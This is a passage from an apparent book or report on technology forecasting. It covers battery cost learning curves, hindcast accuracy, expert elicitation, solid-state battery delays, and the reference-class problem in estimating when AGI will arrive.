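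The best cells on the market also became smaller and lighter for the same energy. From 1991 to 2018, they went from about 200 watt-hours per liter to over 700, and from about 80 watt-hours per kilogram to over 250. Energy per kilogram improved by a little over 4 percent a year, much more slowly than price.

The usual source for recent years is BloombergNEF, a research company that surveys the price of whole battery packs. Colin McKerracher, its head of clean transport, gives an average price of $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and $108 in 2025. A 60-kilowatt-hour pack for an ordinary electric car would have cost about $88,000 at the 2010 price. It would cost a little over $6,000 at the average 2026 price for electric-car packs.

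The average for all packs then rose 5 percent in 2026, to $117. Kothari notes in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time* that this was only the second annual rise since BloombergNEF began tracking prices in 2010, after one in 2022. A year earlier, BloombergNEF had forecast a 3 percent fall to $105, according to EVXL's *Global EV Battery Prices to Drop 3% in 2026, BloombergNEF Forecasts* (2025). EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026) gives the 2025 price as $111 in current dollars, so the forecast fall would have brought it to about $108. The forecast from BloombergNEF, which collects the data, was therefore about 8 percent too low after one year.

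Little of this rise reflects a change in the technology. Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026) attributes it to strong demand for grid-storage batteries, more expensive materials, new Chinese tax policies and American tariffs. Prices rose 23 percent for grid-storage packs and 2 percent for electric-car packs. They rose 16 percent in North America and fell 4 percent in Europe. A forecast of when packs will reach $100 per kWh therefore has to specify a market, since the average buyer already pays $88 in China but pays $145 in North America.

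The earlier falls did not come purely from better technology either. In BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025), Evelina Stoikou, who leads the survey, credited "cut-throat competition" among manufacturers that had too much capacity. A company can lower its price by selling at a loss, without lowering its costs. Researchers would rather use costs, but companies seldom reveal them.

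Stoikou told Kothari that such disturbances are typically too small to change the direction of prices over five or ten years. The record so far supports this. Energy-Storage.News' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (2025) reports that after the rise in 2022, prices fell by 20 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025. Even after the latest rise, packs cost 92 percent less than in 2010.

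### The learning curve and a worked example

A *learning curve* is a regular fall in a technology's cost with each doubling of the total amount produced. It goes back to a 1936 study of airplane costs by Theodore Wright, and people often call it Wright's law. The formula is

cost = a × (cumulative output)^(−b)

where cumulative output is everything the industry has ever made, a is the cost of the first unit, and b sets how steeply the cost falls. Doubling the output multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), however much the industry had made before. The *learning rate* is the share of the cost that disappears with each doubling, 1 − 2^(−b). Ziegler and Trancik estimate it at 20 percent for lithium-ion cells of all shapes, which corresponds to a b of about 0.32.

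Suppose a forecaster wants to know when the average pack will cost $60 per kilowatt-hour in today's money. Each doubling leaves 80 percent of the price, so it goes from $117 to $94, then to $75, then to $60. That takes three doublings. For targets that don't work out so neatly, the number of doublings is

log(117 ÷ 60) ÷ log(1 ÷ 0.8) = 2.99

The forecaster also needs to know how long a doubling takes. If cumulative output grows by 25 percent a year, it doubles in log(2) ÷ log(1.25), or 3.1 years. Three doublings take a little over nine years, so a pack would reach $60 in 2036.

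The 25 percent growth rate is an assumption, and the date depends on it as much as on the learning rate. Colthorpe (2026) reports much faster growth for grid storage in *Global energy storage deployments will see 45% year-on-year ‘growth surge’ in 2026*, but that figure covers one use of batteries in one year. The table shows how many years it would take to reach $60 under other assumptions. Its learning rates of 14 and 30 percent are the lowest and highest that Ziegler and Trancik found in earlier studies.

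| Yearly growth in cumulative output | Learning rate 14% | Learning rate 20% | Learning rate 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 22 years | 15 years | 9 years |
| 25% | 14 years | 9 years | 6 years |
| 40% | 9 years | 6 years | 4 years |

The forecast also depends on the starting price. With the same central assumptions, the 2025 price of $111 gives a date of mid-2034. The 5 percent price rise in 2026 delayed that date by about 1.7 years.

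A simpler method ignores output and extends the past price trend. If the price keeps dropping by 13 percent a year, it reaches $60 in just under five years, around the end of 2031. The two methods disagree because output used to grow much faster than 25 percent a year. With a learning rate of 20 percent, a yearly price fall of 13 percent requires cumulative output to grow by about 55 percent a year, which becomes harder to sustain as an industry gets bigger. With the learning curve, the forecaster at least has to state an assumption about growth that the time trend leaves hidden.

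### Why the learning rate is uncertain

Much of the range from 14 to 30 percent comes from choices about data. Cylindrical cells alone have a learning rate of 24 percent, compared with 20 percent for cells of all shapes. Measuring output in units of energy instead of numbers of cells lowers the rate for all shapes to 19 percent. The choice of years matters more. Ziegler and Trancik calculated a learning rate for every period of seven years or longer between 1991 and 2016, and the results for all cells and for cylindrical cells together covered nearly every published rate.

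Small differences of this kind shift dates by many years. When Ziegler and Trancik extended the price series that earlier studies had used, the price of a cell reached $75 per kilowatt-hour (in 2018 dollars) in 2009 on one series and in 2027 on another. In 2026 the average cell for an electric car costs $78 per kilowatt-hour in current dollars, according to Joule Post, which is less than $75 in 2018 dollars. The price therefore crossed the threshold within the range, but an 18-year range would not have helped a carmaker much.

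Forecasters also have to decide which improvements to count. If they include storing more energy in the same volume, the learning rate for cells of all shapes rises from 20 to 27 percent. The higher rate makes more sense for phones and cars than for a battery next to a solar farm, where size hardly matters.

A harder problem is that nobody can tell from these data why prices fell. Price correlates about equally well with time, cumulative output and the number of patents, because all three increased together. Each doubling of patent filings went with a 40 percent fall in price. If research drove most of the improvement, building more factories would speed the arrival of the $60 pack by less than the learning curve implies. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tested forecasts for many technologies and found that those based on output were only slightly more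 accurate than those based on time alone. The two methods usually erred in the same direction and by a similar amount.

### Testing trends on the past

A good fit to old data is weak evidence that a trend will forecast well, so researchers use *hindcasts*. They make a forecast from some past year, using only the data available before then, and compare it with what happened next. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, hindcast the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing, beer and many industrial chemicals. They made 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, each using only the five latest yearly changes in cost.

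In their model, a technology's cost changes by a steady percentage each year, plus or minus a random shock. The shocks do not cancel out, because next year's change starts from wherever this year's shock left the cost. If h is the horizon in years and m is the number of past changes used to estimate the trend, the average squared error grows roughly in proportion to

h + h²/m

The h term comes from the accumulating shocks, and the h²/m term comes from getting the average rate of change slightly wrong, which adds more error the further ahead the forecast goes. With five past changes (m = 5), the expression is 1.2 at one year and 30 at ten years, so the squared error is 25 times as large at ten years as at one, and the typical error is five times as large.

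The actual errors grew with the forecast horizon, as the formula predicts, but they were larger than predicted at every horizon because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond added a correction for this and could then predict how large the errors would be. This lets a forecaster attach a probability to a trend. Solar panel prices, for example, fell by an average of about 10 percent a year over 33 years of data. At that rate, the price would fall by more than four-fifths between 2013 and 2030. Farmer and Lafond estimated a chance of about 5 percent that panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

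The same formulas give a rough answer for batteries. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also fluctuate more, and their fitted line implies yearly shocks of around 13 percent for something that improves as fast as lithium-ion cells have. If prices are expected to keep falling at the historical rate of 13 percent a year, the chance of a $60 pack is about even by the end of 2031 and nearly 90 percent by the end of 2036. Even with random shocks included, the estimate depends heavily on how fast output grows. If cumulative output grows by only 25 percent a year and the learning rate stays at 20 percent, the chance by the end of 2036 is only slightly better than even.

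The test makes trends look more reliable than they are. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known which technologies to leave out. Many of the records are also short, and there is some evidence that progress was slower than the trends predicted at horizons beyond 11 years. The result applies best to a technology like lithium-ion, whose cost has fallen for decades, and poorly to one that has been getting cheaper for only five years.

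### Trends against expert judgement

An alternative is to ask specialists, who may know about a coming improvement before it affects any price. In an *expert elicitation*, researchers ask each specialist for a range of future costs and how likely they are. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021), Jing Meng of University College London and three colleagues compared such forecasts with trend forecasts for six energy technologies that had both. They used four trend methods, each based on either output or time, and checked all the forecasts against actual costs in 2019.

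Forecasts from trends were more accurate than those from experts who worked on the technologies. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a research institute's account of the study, explains that both methods gave ranges meant to leave a 5 percent chance that the real cost would fall below them and a 5 percent chance that it would fall above. The ranges from trends contained the real cost much more often, and the middle forecast from trends was closer to it for five of the six technologies. Both methods' middle forecasts were too high for five of the six, so both usually underestimated how quickly the technologies would become cheaper.

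A 2015 survey of experts on wind power went wrong in the same way. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that experts questioned in 2020 expected costs in 2050 to be half what experts had predicted in 2015. Costs had fallen so fast in those five years that the earlier forecasts were already out of date.

Experts are not always too pessimistic. Meng and colleagues warn that they studied only a few technologies, over ten years at most, and that the costs of energy technologies tend to move together. They suspect that government policies and market forces across the energy sector made them all cheaper than past data suggested. Farmer and Lafond report that for several decades, forecasts put the cost of American nuclear power at about a third of the real figure. The fusion forecasts in Takeda's list were also too optimistic.

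The evidence more strongly suggests that experts are too sure of themselves. Meng and colleagues found that experts generally gave narrower ranges for 2030 than trend-based forecasts did, even though the experts' earlier ranges had missed more often. Where a long price record exists, it makes sense to start from the trend and consult experts mainly for specific reasons it might break.

A new technology has no such record, and experts are especially poor at estimating its cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that Sievert and colleagues developed in 2024 to get around this. They ask experts to rate how complex a design is and how much it has to be customized, which experts can judge reliably. They then look up the learning rates of existing technologies with similar ratings. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power,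 83 to 100 percent of the resulting cost ranges overlapped with real costs. The method supplies a learning rate, but the forecaster still has to find out when production will start.

### Solid-state and lithium-air cells

That starting date is the weak point in forecasts of new batteries. Solid-state designs replace the liquid with a solid, and many also bring back the metallic lithium electrode that made Exxon's cells dangerous. They use it because it stores more energy per kilogram and engineers hope the solid will block the needles.

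Toyota has worked on solid-state batteries for longer than most. Huxiu (虎嗅网), in *充电10分钟、续航3000里，丰田电动汽车想超车了？* (2026), reports that the company started in 2008 and had a prototype in 2010. Huxiu's article is a commentary that favors Chinese manufacturers, but Ifeng (凤凰网科技), in *固态电池量产倒计时* (2026), also reports that Toyota moved mass production from 2026 to 2028. QuantumScape told investors in 2020 that it would begin commercial production in 2024. Hively (2026), in *Honda has a new partner for the advancement of solid-state battery technology*, reports that production under QuantumScape's partnership with Honda is now expected to start in 2027.

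Samsung SDI and BYD have also named 2027, according to *Samsung SDI to Start Mass Production of All-Solid-State Batteries in 2027* (Gasgoo, 2026) and *BYD is 'leading' the solid-state battery race* (Johnson, 2026).

| Company | Date of statement | What it promised | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota | 2020 | A key breakthrough by the end of the year | Missed; in 2023 it said the technology needed more work |
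| QuantumScape | 2020 | Commercial production in 2024 | Missed |
| Toyota | Before mid-2026 | Mass production in 2026 | Missed; now 2028 |
| Samsung SDI | July 2026 | Mass production in the second half of 2027 | Not yet due |
| QuantumScape and Honda | August 2026 | Production from 2027 | Not yet due |
| BYD | September 2026 | A first car in 2027 | Not yet due |

All three promises that have come due failed. The sample is tiny, and it leans toward companies whose delays were newsworthy. The 2027 dates are also more credible than the earlier ones, because a company that promises production next year at a named plant, as Samsung SDI does, faces fewer unknowns than one still choosing its materials.

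Lithium-air cells are much further from the market. They would take in oxygen from the air instead of carrying a heavy positive electrode, which could in theory make them far lighter than any lithium-ion cell. In 2009 IBM started a project to build a lithium-air battery that would take a car 500 miles, and it hoped for commercial batteries by about 2020. No carmaker sells a car with one.

The solid-state delays come mainly from manufacturing, not from whether the cells work. Hawkins (2026), in *Solid-State Production Timelines*, checked the claims of Toyota, QuantumScape, Samsung SDI, Solid Power and Factorial Energy. All five had working cells in a laboratory or a test vehicle, but none had yet run a full-scale factory line making cells for sale. Huxiu explains that Toyota's sulfide material has to be kept away from moisture and oxygen, and that a production line costs three to five times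 as much as one for liquid cells. In this respect solid-state batteries resemble ITER more than the laser at Livermore, where the fuel itself did not burn as expected.

A forecaster can apply a learning curve to solid-state cells, but it gives the length of only one stage. Huxiu puts the cost of a fully solid cell at 2.2 yuan per watt-hour, against 0.3 for a liquid one. If the solid cell's cost falls 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative output, it would take about nine doublings, to roughly 500 times today's total, to match the liquid cell's current cost. Nine doublings could happen quickly from a small pilot line. But the calculation doesn't show when the first large factory will open, and liquid cells will become cheaper in the meantime.

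It is also unclear whether a new kind of cell should be treated as starting with zero experience. Solid-state manufacturers can borrow some equipment and experience from the lithium-ion industry, so part of the cost may already be far down its own learning curve. *The structure of technological learning* studied this problem in machines that split water into hydrogen and oxygen. Even with the same learning rate, projections differed materially depending on how much experience the variants of a technology shared.

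Sodium-ion cells, another new type, show how hard it can be to beat an existing product on price. They are already on sale in China, and BloombergNEF first included them in its price survey in 2026. According to Joule Post, they cost $80 per kilowatt-hour, compared with $58 for lithium iron phosphate cells, the cheapest lithium-ion type.

"Solid-state" has also become a vague milestone, because Chinese carmakers already sell cars with semi-solid batteries, which keep some of the liquid electrolyte. According to Huxiu, manufacturers installed 31.7 gigawatt-hours of these batteries in 2025, almost four times as much as the year before. Anyone forecasting when solid-state cars will arrive has to specify how much liquid the cells may contain.

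### What a trend can date

*CATL pushes ahead with 20 Ah solid-state EV batteries* (Johnson, 2026) reports that CATL, the world's largest battery maker, is aiming for solid-state cells that store 500 watt-hours per kilogram. A forecaster can treat this as two separate events. One is the sale of any cell that stores 500 watt-hours per kilogram, solid-state or not. The best commercial cells passed 250 in 2018, and at a little over 4 percent growth a year, that figure would double in about 16 years, reaching 500 around 2034. The same trend puts the best cells at about 350 in 2026, and lithium-ion cells with silicon can already reach 400, so the estimate looks reasonable or slightly late.

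The trend gives no date for the other event, the sale of a solid-state cell. Energy per kilogram rose because chemists kept finding better materials, but you can't tell from the record of that rise which material comes next. Solid-state cells might carry the trend to 500 watt-hours per kilogram, or silicon might get there first and leave carmakers with less reason to pay for solid-state cells. The trend could also stop, because any pair of electrode materials can hold only a limited amount of energy.

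Trends are therefore a good way to estimate when an industry will reach a given cost or level of performance on a path it is already following. They cannot be used to estimate when a new mechanism, such as Yoshino's electrode in 1985, will first work, because there is nothing to measure until it does.

Trend forecasts also fail when nobody can express the milestone in the trend's units. Matt Redifer's 2016 forecast of electric aircraft within five to ten years depended on the battery trend continuing. Batteries have kept improving, and the ten years have now passed. But whether today's cells are good enough depends on how far the aircraft must fly, how many passengers it carries and what they will pay. Without a required number of watt-hours per kilogram, nobody can tell from the battery trend whether cells are good enough. Extending a rising score on an AI test to predict a date for AGI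 has the same problem, because nobody has established what score would count as AGI.

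## Choosing which technologies to compare

Nobody has a measured trend that leads to AGI, so forecasters often estimate a date from how long other technologies took. The estimate depends on which technologies they choose. Fusion and solid-state batteries suggest a long wait, while the airplane and the nuclear reactor suggest that a breakthrough can come within a few years of a leading expert doubting it.

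### One case, many classes

Philosophers call this the *reference-class problem*. In Alan Hájek's 2007 description, it arises when a single event can be classified in several ways and each classification gives it a different probability. A fifty-year-old smoker who runs marathons can be grouped with other smokers, other marathon runners or other fifty-year-olds. Each group has its own death rate, and mortality records can't be used to choose between them. Combining the features narrows the group, but each added detail leaves fewer people to count, and a complete description fits only that one person. Hájek argued that the problem affects every theory of probability, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief.

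Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, argue that statistical tools can greatly reduce the reference class problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case. An insurer with a million customers can check which groupings predict deaths well. AGI will arrive for the first time only once, so nobody can check a forecast of its arrival this way.

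Planners of large construction projects manage this problem with a three-step method, which Flyvbjerg (2006) describes in *From Nobel Prize to project management*. They find a class of similar past projects, work out how the results were distributed, and place the new project in that distribution. The class must be "broad enough to be statistically meaningful" but narrow enough for its projects to be comparable with the new one.

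Flyvbjerg's data on cost overruns include 172 road projects, 46 rail projects, and 34 bridges and tunnels. About 80 percent of the road projects overran their budgets by 32 percent or less, so planners who want an 80 percent chance of staying within budget add 32 percent to the estimate. For rail they add 57 percent.

Consultants first used these figures in 2004, on a planned tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters estimated a basic cost of £255 million and added 25 percent for risk and optimism, bringing the total to about £320 million. The consultants treated the tram as a rail project and raised the estimate to £400 million. Treating it as a road project would have given £337 million. A tram is easy to classify, but the British scheme counts guided buses as rail if they run on tracks and as road if they run on wheels, so two very similar projects can get budgets that differ by almost a fifth.

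Flyvbjerg could defend his reference classes because statistical tests showed that projects within each one had similar risks. He warns that precedents are harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. Almost no technologies are closely comparable to AGI, so any class with many members includes some that have little in common with AGI.

### Four classes for AGI

AGI would be software, and software projects usually have a planned completion date, so one could estimate its arrival by adding a typical overrun to the developer's date. The British guidance that Flyvbjerg describes adds between 10 and 200 percent to the budgets of computing projects. If delays were as large as cost overruns, which is a big assumption, a company that promised AGI in four years would take between about four and a half and twelve years. Software can also arrive earlier than expected. Cato Unbound's *Predictions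 Aren't Very Reliable, Including about AI* (2018) uses AlphaGo's unexpectedly early win at Go to criticize a scholar who put human-level AI "somewhere between a century and infinity" away.

Comparisons with grand scientific goals suggest a longer wait. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, lists 11 such goals with a median completion time of 75 years. Counting from the founding of AI research in 1956, that would put AGI in 2031. But 70 of those years have already passed without AGI, so the goals that took less time are no longer very informative, and the rest suggest a later date.

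*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) explains that economists often call AI a *general-purpose technology*, one that can spread through a whole economy. Electricity is the standard example. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but electric motors did not provide most of the power in American factories until around 1920. Those four decades show how long an existing invention took to spread, so they can help forecast when AGI will transform the economy, but they hardly help forecast when someone will build it.

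Some forecasters think AI doesn't belong with earlier general-purpose technologies. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) predicts that AI will begin improving itself in a repeating loop within two to ten years, which electricity never did. If that happens, the slow spread of past inventions will be a poor guide to AI. Choosing which technologies to compare with AI therefore already involves a judgment about what AI will do.

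Comparing a technology with long-promised inventions seems to give the longest estimates. In the MetaFilter thread *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), about Yudkowsky's essay on AGI, one reader replied that AI had been ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive. Fusion and planetary colonies fit this class well, but so does human flight, which people wanted for centuries before they achieved it. If the class includes only promises that are still unfulfilled, it contains no completed waits, so it can't be used to estimate how long such inventions take.

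A class can also be so broad that it means very little. Fisher and Severini describe how the inventor Ray Kurzweil places the first chemical structures, living things, brains and machines on a single accelerating curve, which leads to a merger of human and artificial intelligence in the mid-2040s. Theodore Modis, whose research supplied much of Kurzweil's data, thinks the same history follows S-shaped curves that eventually flatten. But when Modis fitted such a curve to internet use in 2005, he expected it to level off at about 72 percent, and the American figure has since passed 90 percent. Fisher and Severini conclude that people who disagree about AI's long-term future mostly disagree about how to read the history of technology.

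### When to start the clock

A class of technologies also needs a rule for when each wait begins. The table gives two possible starting points for the airplane and the reactor, and it also includes three slower cases.

| Technology | Start of the wait | Arrival | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight | George Cayley's design with fixed wings, 1799 | 1903 | 104 |
| Powered flight | The Wright brothers take up the problem, 1899 | 1903 | 4 |
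| Nuclear chain reaction | Leo Szilard's idea, 1933 | 1942 | 9 |
| Nuclear chain reaction | Discovery of fission, 1938 | 1942 | 4 |
| Lithium-ion cell on sale | Exxon's cell, 1976 | 1991 | 15 |
| Toyota's solid-state cell in mass production | Toyota's program, 2008 | Not yet | At least 18 |
| Fusion power on a grid | Early research, 1950s | Not yet | About 70 so far |

Flight can be one of the fastest cases or one of the slowest, depending on the starting date. It looks fast when measured from 1899, when the Wright brothers began their work, but nobody could have known then that they would succeed first. A comparison with fusion should measure both technologies from a similar stage, such as the first serious research. On that basis, flight took longer than fusion has so far.

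The start date also matters for AGI. A forecaster who counts from 1956 has to account for 70 years without success, while one who thinks serious work began around 2000, a date Davidson also considers, has to account for only 26.

### What Wright and Fermi said

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, uses two of the fast cases as evidence in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He argues that key technologies very often still seem decades away five years before they arrive, even to the scientists working on them. By his account, Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he ran the first reactor.

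Yudkowsky explains these errors by saying that not knowing how to solve a problem feels much the same whether the solution is fifty years away or two. A researcher who says "fifty years" may therefore only mean that they can't see a solution yet. The philosopher Toby Ord draws a more limited conclusion from the same two cases in *The Precipice* (2020). He says that when a leading scientist confidently dismisses a technology, people have reason to be sceptical of it, but they should not bet their lives that the scientist is right.

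Michael Aird's reply to both writers, *Failures in technology forecasting?* (2020), examines the stories. He agrees with most of the writers' conclusions but thinks the stories support them less clearly than the writers suggest.

The evidence for Wright's forecast is a 1908 speech to the Aéro-Club de France, in which he recalled what he had said seven years earlier. Aird suggests that Wright may have invented the remark, misremembered it, or only been expressing frustration. Other evidence suggests that he probably said something similar, but the number is in doubt. In the biography that Orville authorized, Fred Kelly reports that Wilbur said in 1901 that nobody would fly for a thousand years. The brothers had just had a discouraging season, because their new glider produced much less lift than they had calculated. That autumn they built a small wind tunnel to test model wings, and within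 months they had better figures. The remark therefore seems to have been a private complaint at a low point.

Fermi's words are better known, though they come from Szilard's later recollections. Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", and when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, he said ten percent. Rabi answered that ten percent is not remote if we may die of it. Yudkowsky's "90 percent confidence" is the same estimate, expressed as the probability that a chain reaction was not possible.

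Fermi estimated a ten percent chance that a chain reaction was possible at all, rather than predicting a date. Events with a ten percent chance should happen one time in ten, so, as Aird points out, nobody can tell from a single case whether the estimate was bad. A commenter on Aird's post replied that the exact number matters little, because Fermi plainly lacked most of the information he needed to settle the question. That is true, but he soon had some of it. By March 1939, experiments at Columbia University had shown that splitting uranium releases extra neutrons, which a chain reaction requires.

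Yudkowsky also says he believes Fermi predicted in 1940 that fission power, if possible, would take fifty years. He says he did not keep the citation, so the claim should not count as evidence.

Ord's third case is Rutherford's "moonshine" remark about atomic energy. Ord explains in a footnote that the remark annoyed Szilard into looking for a way to harness atomic energy. Aird finds the forecast's failure less surprising for this reason, since the forecast helped bring about the result. A commenter on Aird's post drew the opposite conclusion, that a forecast which provokes its own refutation shows how unpredictable technology is. Ord's footnote adds that Rutherford may have been hiding what he saw as a potential weapon, in which case his remark is not evidence of how well experts forecast.

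The stories are good evidence that a long estimate from a leading expert can be badly wrong. They don't show how often this happens, and we would need a count of cases to support Yudkowsky's "very often".

### How lists of cases go wrong

Aird suspects that Yudkowsky and Ord either looked for cases that supported their argument or already knew of some. Choosing cases this way can turn up failures even if failures are rare. If experts had made 1,000 confident forecasts that some technology was far off, and 99 percent were right, the ten wrong ones would still provide more than enough examples for an essay. Aird also notes that the computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the Fermi case, and that writers may keep returning to the same few examples because clear ones are hard to find.

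Daniel Kokotajlo replied in the comments that hand-picked cases still count as evidence if the pool is small. If history contains only 100 important technologies, and flight and nuclear weapons both surprised almost everyone, then at least 2 percent of important technologies did so. This gives a sound minimum, but 2 percent is far below what Yudkowsky claims. Wartime secrecy also contributed a lot to the surprise over nuclear weapons. Even Harry Truman did not learn that the United States was building the bomb until he became president.

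As a better test, Kokotajlo proposed checking how many technologies in a collection by AI Impacts, a research group, had surprised experts at the time. The group had selected technologies that broke sharply with earlier trends, without considering whether experts expected them. This sample would still overrepresent surprises, but much less than one that a writer picked to illustrate them.

Lists of successes have the opposite fault because they leave out abandoned projects. About 60 percent of the curriculum teams Seymour Fox counted finished within ten years. If he had counted only the teams that finished, the success rate would have appeared to be 100 percent. Davidson acknowledges the same bias in his list of 11 goals and lowers one of his estimates to allow for it.

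Lists of failed promises leave out the promises that people kept. The joke that fusion is always ten years away is even more biased in this way, because people say this about a technology only while they are waiting for it. Once it arrives, they forget how long they were told it was coming.

In a made-up example, 100 technologies each have a one-in-ten chance of arriving in any given year. The expected wait for each one is always ten years, so "ten years away" is a correct forecast every year until it arrives. After 30 years, about 96 of them have arrived. The other four have been ten years away for three decades, and people joke about them, although no forecaster has made a mistake. The similar joke about fusion is therefore very weak evidence, on its own, that forecasts of fusion were too optimistic. Missed dates are better evidence, provided that someone collects forecast dates for other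 technologies in the same way.

### Building a fairer comparison

The best way to avoid a biased selection is to write down the rule for including cases before looking at how they turned out. The rule should define what kind of technology counts, when the wait starts and which milestone ends it. The forecaster then has to search for every case that fits, including abandoned projects and those still in progress.

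To estimate how long a new kind of battery takes to reach the market, one could include every new kind of rechargeable cell that a large company tried to develop, and measure the time from the first published cell or announced program to the first lasting product. Three cases fit this rule. Lithium-ion cells took 15 years, while Toyota's solid-state program has gone 18 years without a product and IBM's lithium-air project has gone 17.

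A forecaster who used only the finished case would expect a wait of 15 years. Of all three cases, however, only one had reached the market within 17 years. The unfinished cases have no completion time yet, but they show that the wait can be long, so leaving them out makes the estimate too short. Three cases are far too few for a real forecast, and a proper search would change the result. Sodium-ion cells, for example, are already on sale and would raise the success rate if they met the rule for inclusion.

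A good test of a rule for choosing comparison technologies is whether someone could have written it when the work began, because a rule written later can easily depend on the outcome. A commenter on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* objected to Davidson's description of AGI as highly ambitious, arguing that people know AGI is ambitious because nobody managed to build it in 65 years. If a forecaster lowers the odds because the goal is ambitious, and lowers them again because 65 years have passed without success, they count the same failure twice. One answer is that AGI would have seemed just as ambitious in 1956, since it would automate nearly all human work.

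Since no rule for choosing a reference class is clearly right, it makes sense to try several classes and report all the results. For the Edinburgh tram, the road and rail classes gave estimates of £337 million and £400 million. Reporting both shows that the choice of class changed the estimate by about £63 million, which a single average would have hidden. If the results for AGI range from a few years to many decades, reporting only the middle of that range would suggest more certainty than the history supports.

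### Features that should change the estimate

Technologies in the same class still differ in ways that should affect how long a breakthrough takes. Five features seem worth checking, though the evidence for them comes mostly from a few well-known cases.

One thing to compare is whether people already had proof that the technology was possible. Birds proved that something heavier than air could fly, and the Sun proves that fusion releases energy. Fermi had no such proof for a chain reaction in 1939, so he had to allow for the chance that it would never work. But such proof is little help in predicting timing, because flight and fusion both had it from the start and still took many decades. For AGI, the human brain would be the obvious proof, although Fisher and Severini note that philosophers such as John Searle deny that a machine could have the same kind of intelligence.

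The number of routes to the goal also matters. *Technology Forecasting*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, argues that pessimists often focus on one approach when only one of many has to work. A technology that needs five independent steps, each with an even chance, succeeds about 3 percent of the time, while one that needs only one of five such routes to work succeeds about 97 percent of the time. Fusion is an example, because a laser reached an energy gain above 1 before any tokamak did.

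Fast trial and error probably shortens the wait for a breakthrough. The Wrights could test many wing shapes in their wind tunnel in the time it took to build and fly one glider. At the National Ignition Facility, researchers can change the fuel pellet or the laser pulse between shots, and the energy released per shot rose quickly. But physicists have to build a much larger tokamak to learn whether it works, and the planned start of one, ITER, is 28 years after the project's founding.

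Technologies usually develop more slowly when each attempt is expensive, because funders pay for few attempts. The estimated cost of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor, is hundreds of times that of Fermi's first fission reactor. But the United States built the first atomic bombs within about three years, even though they needed extremely expensive materials, because the government was willing to pay almost any price during the war. Progress can also be slow when attempts are cheap. People built gliders and model aircraft for a century before the first powered airplane flight in 1903.

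The amount of work going into a field, and how fast it grows, can matter more than the number of years that pass. Fisher and Severini cite a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, which found that research productivity across the economy halves about every 13 years. A field with that decline would have to double its research effort every 13 years, or about 5.5 percent growth a year, to keep progressing at the same pace. A field that grows much faster than that can do several decades of ordinary work in one decade. When Davidson counts research effort or computing power instead of calendar years, his estimates for AGI rise by a factor of two to four.

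The last feature is a measurable path to the goal. From 1941 Fermi's group built a series of test piles of uranium and graphite and measured how many new neutrons each neutron led to. A chain reaction needs a value of at least 1. Their first pile gave 0.87, and by the summer of 1942 their measurements had passed 1, so before they finished the reactor that December they had good reason to expect it to work. Fermi had no such number when he estimated a ten percent chance in 1939. A measurable path makes the remaining time much easier to estimate, though not necessarily shorter.

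These features are most useful for choosing between classes of technologies, or for adjusting an estimate within a class. None of them gives a number of years by itself. A forecaster should score every technology in the class on these features, since people can easily notice fast trial and error only in the technologies that succeeded.

### When the comparison is only an analogy

Many people who compare AI with other technologies say they are taking the outside view without forecasting from a reference class of similar cases. In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), Kokotajlo argues that this makes weak arguments seem better supported than they are. Psychologists tested forecasts from reference classes and found that they worked well, but people now also use "outside view" to mean extending a trend, deferring to a survey, guessing how much to correct for a suspected bias, or feeling that a claim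 sounds like science fiction. Kokotajlo's impression is that only about 20 percent of the uses he hears involve a reference class.

People sometimes give the same forecast opposite labels. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* treats a well-known forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra as an inside view because it relies on a detailed model of how AI will develop. Kokotajlo has heard people call the same model both an inside view and an outside view.

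He proposes that people stop using the terms and name their method instead. He describes an analogy as like a reference class with lower standards, because it can rest on few cases and looser similarities. He doesn't object to analogies, as long as people call them analogies.

A reviewer of the essay replied that misuse is a poor reason to abandon a useful word, and that asking people what they mean would be enough. Another reader still finds it helpful to distinguish arguments based on patterns in past events from those based on how a thing works. Kokotajlo agreed that asking is sensible but stood by his own advice to drop the word. All of them want forecasters to say which method they used, and they disagree mainly about whether to keep the word.

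Comparing AGI only with fusion gives a forecaster a sample of one. The comparison can show that knowing the physics is not enough, or that a demonstration can come decades before a product. To estimate a probability, the forecaster would have to add the other technologies in the same class, including those that succeeded.

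## Turning the comparisons into a probability

A forecaster who has chosen a class of technologies and knows roughly how long they took still has to estimate the chance that a particular technology will arrive within the next ten years. This requires a starting estimate of the chance of a breakthrough in a typical year, set as if work had not yet begun, and a rule for lowering that estimate as years pass without a breakthrough.

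### If the yearly chance were known

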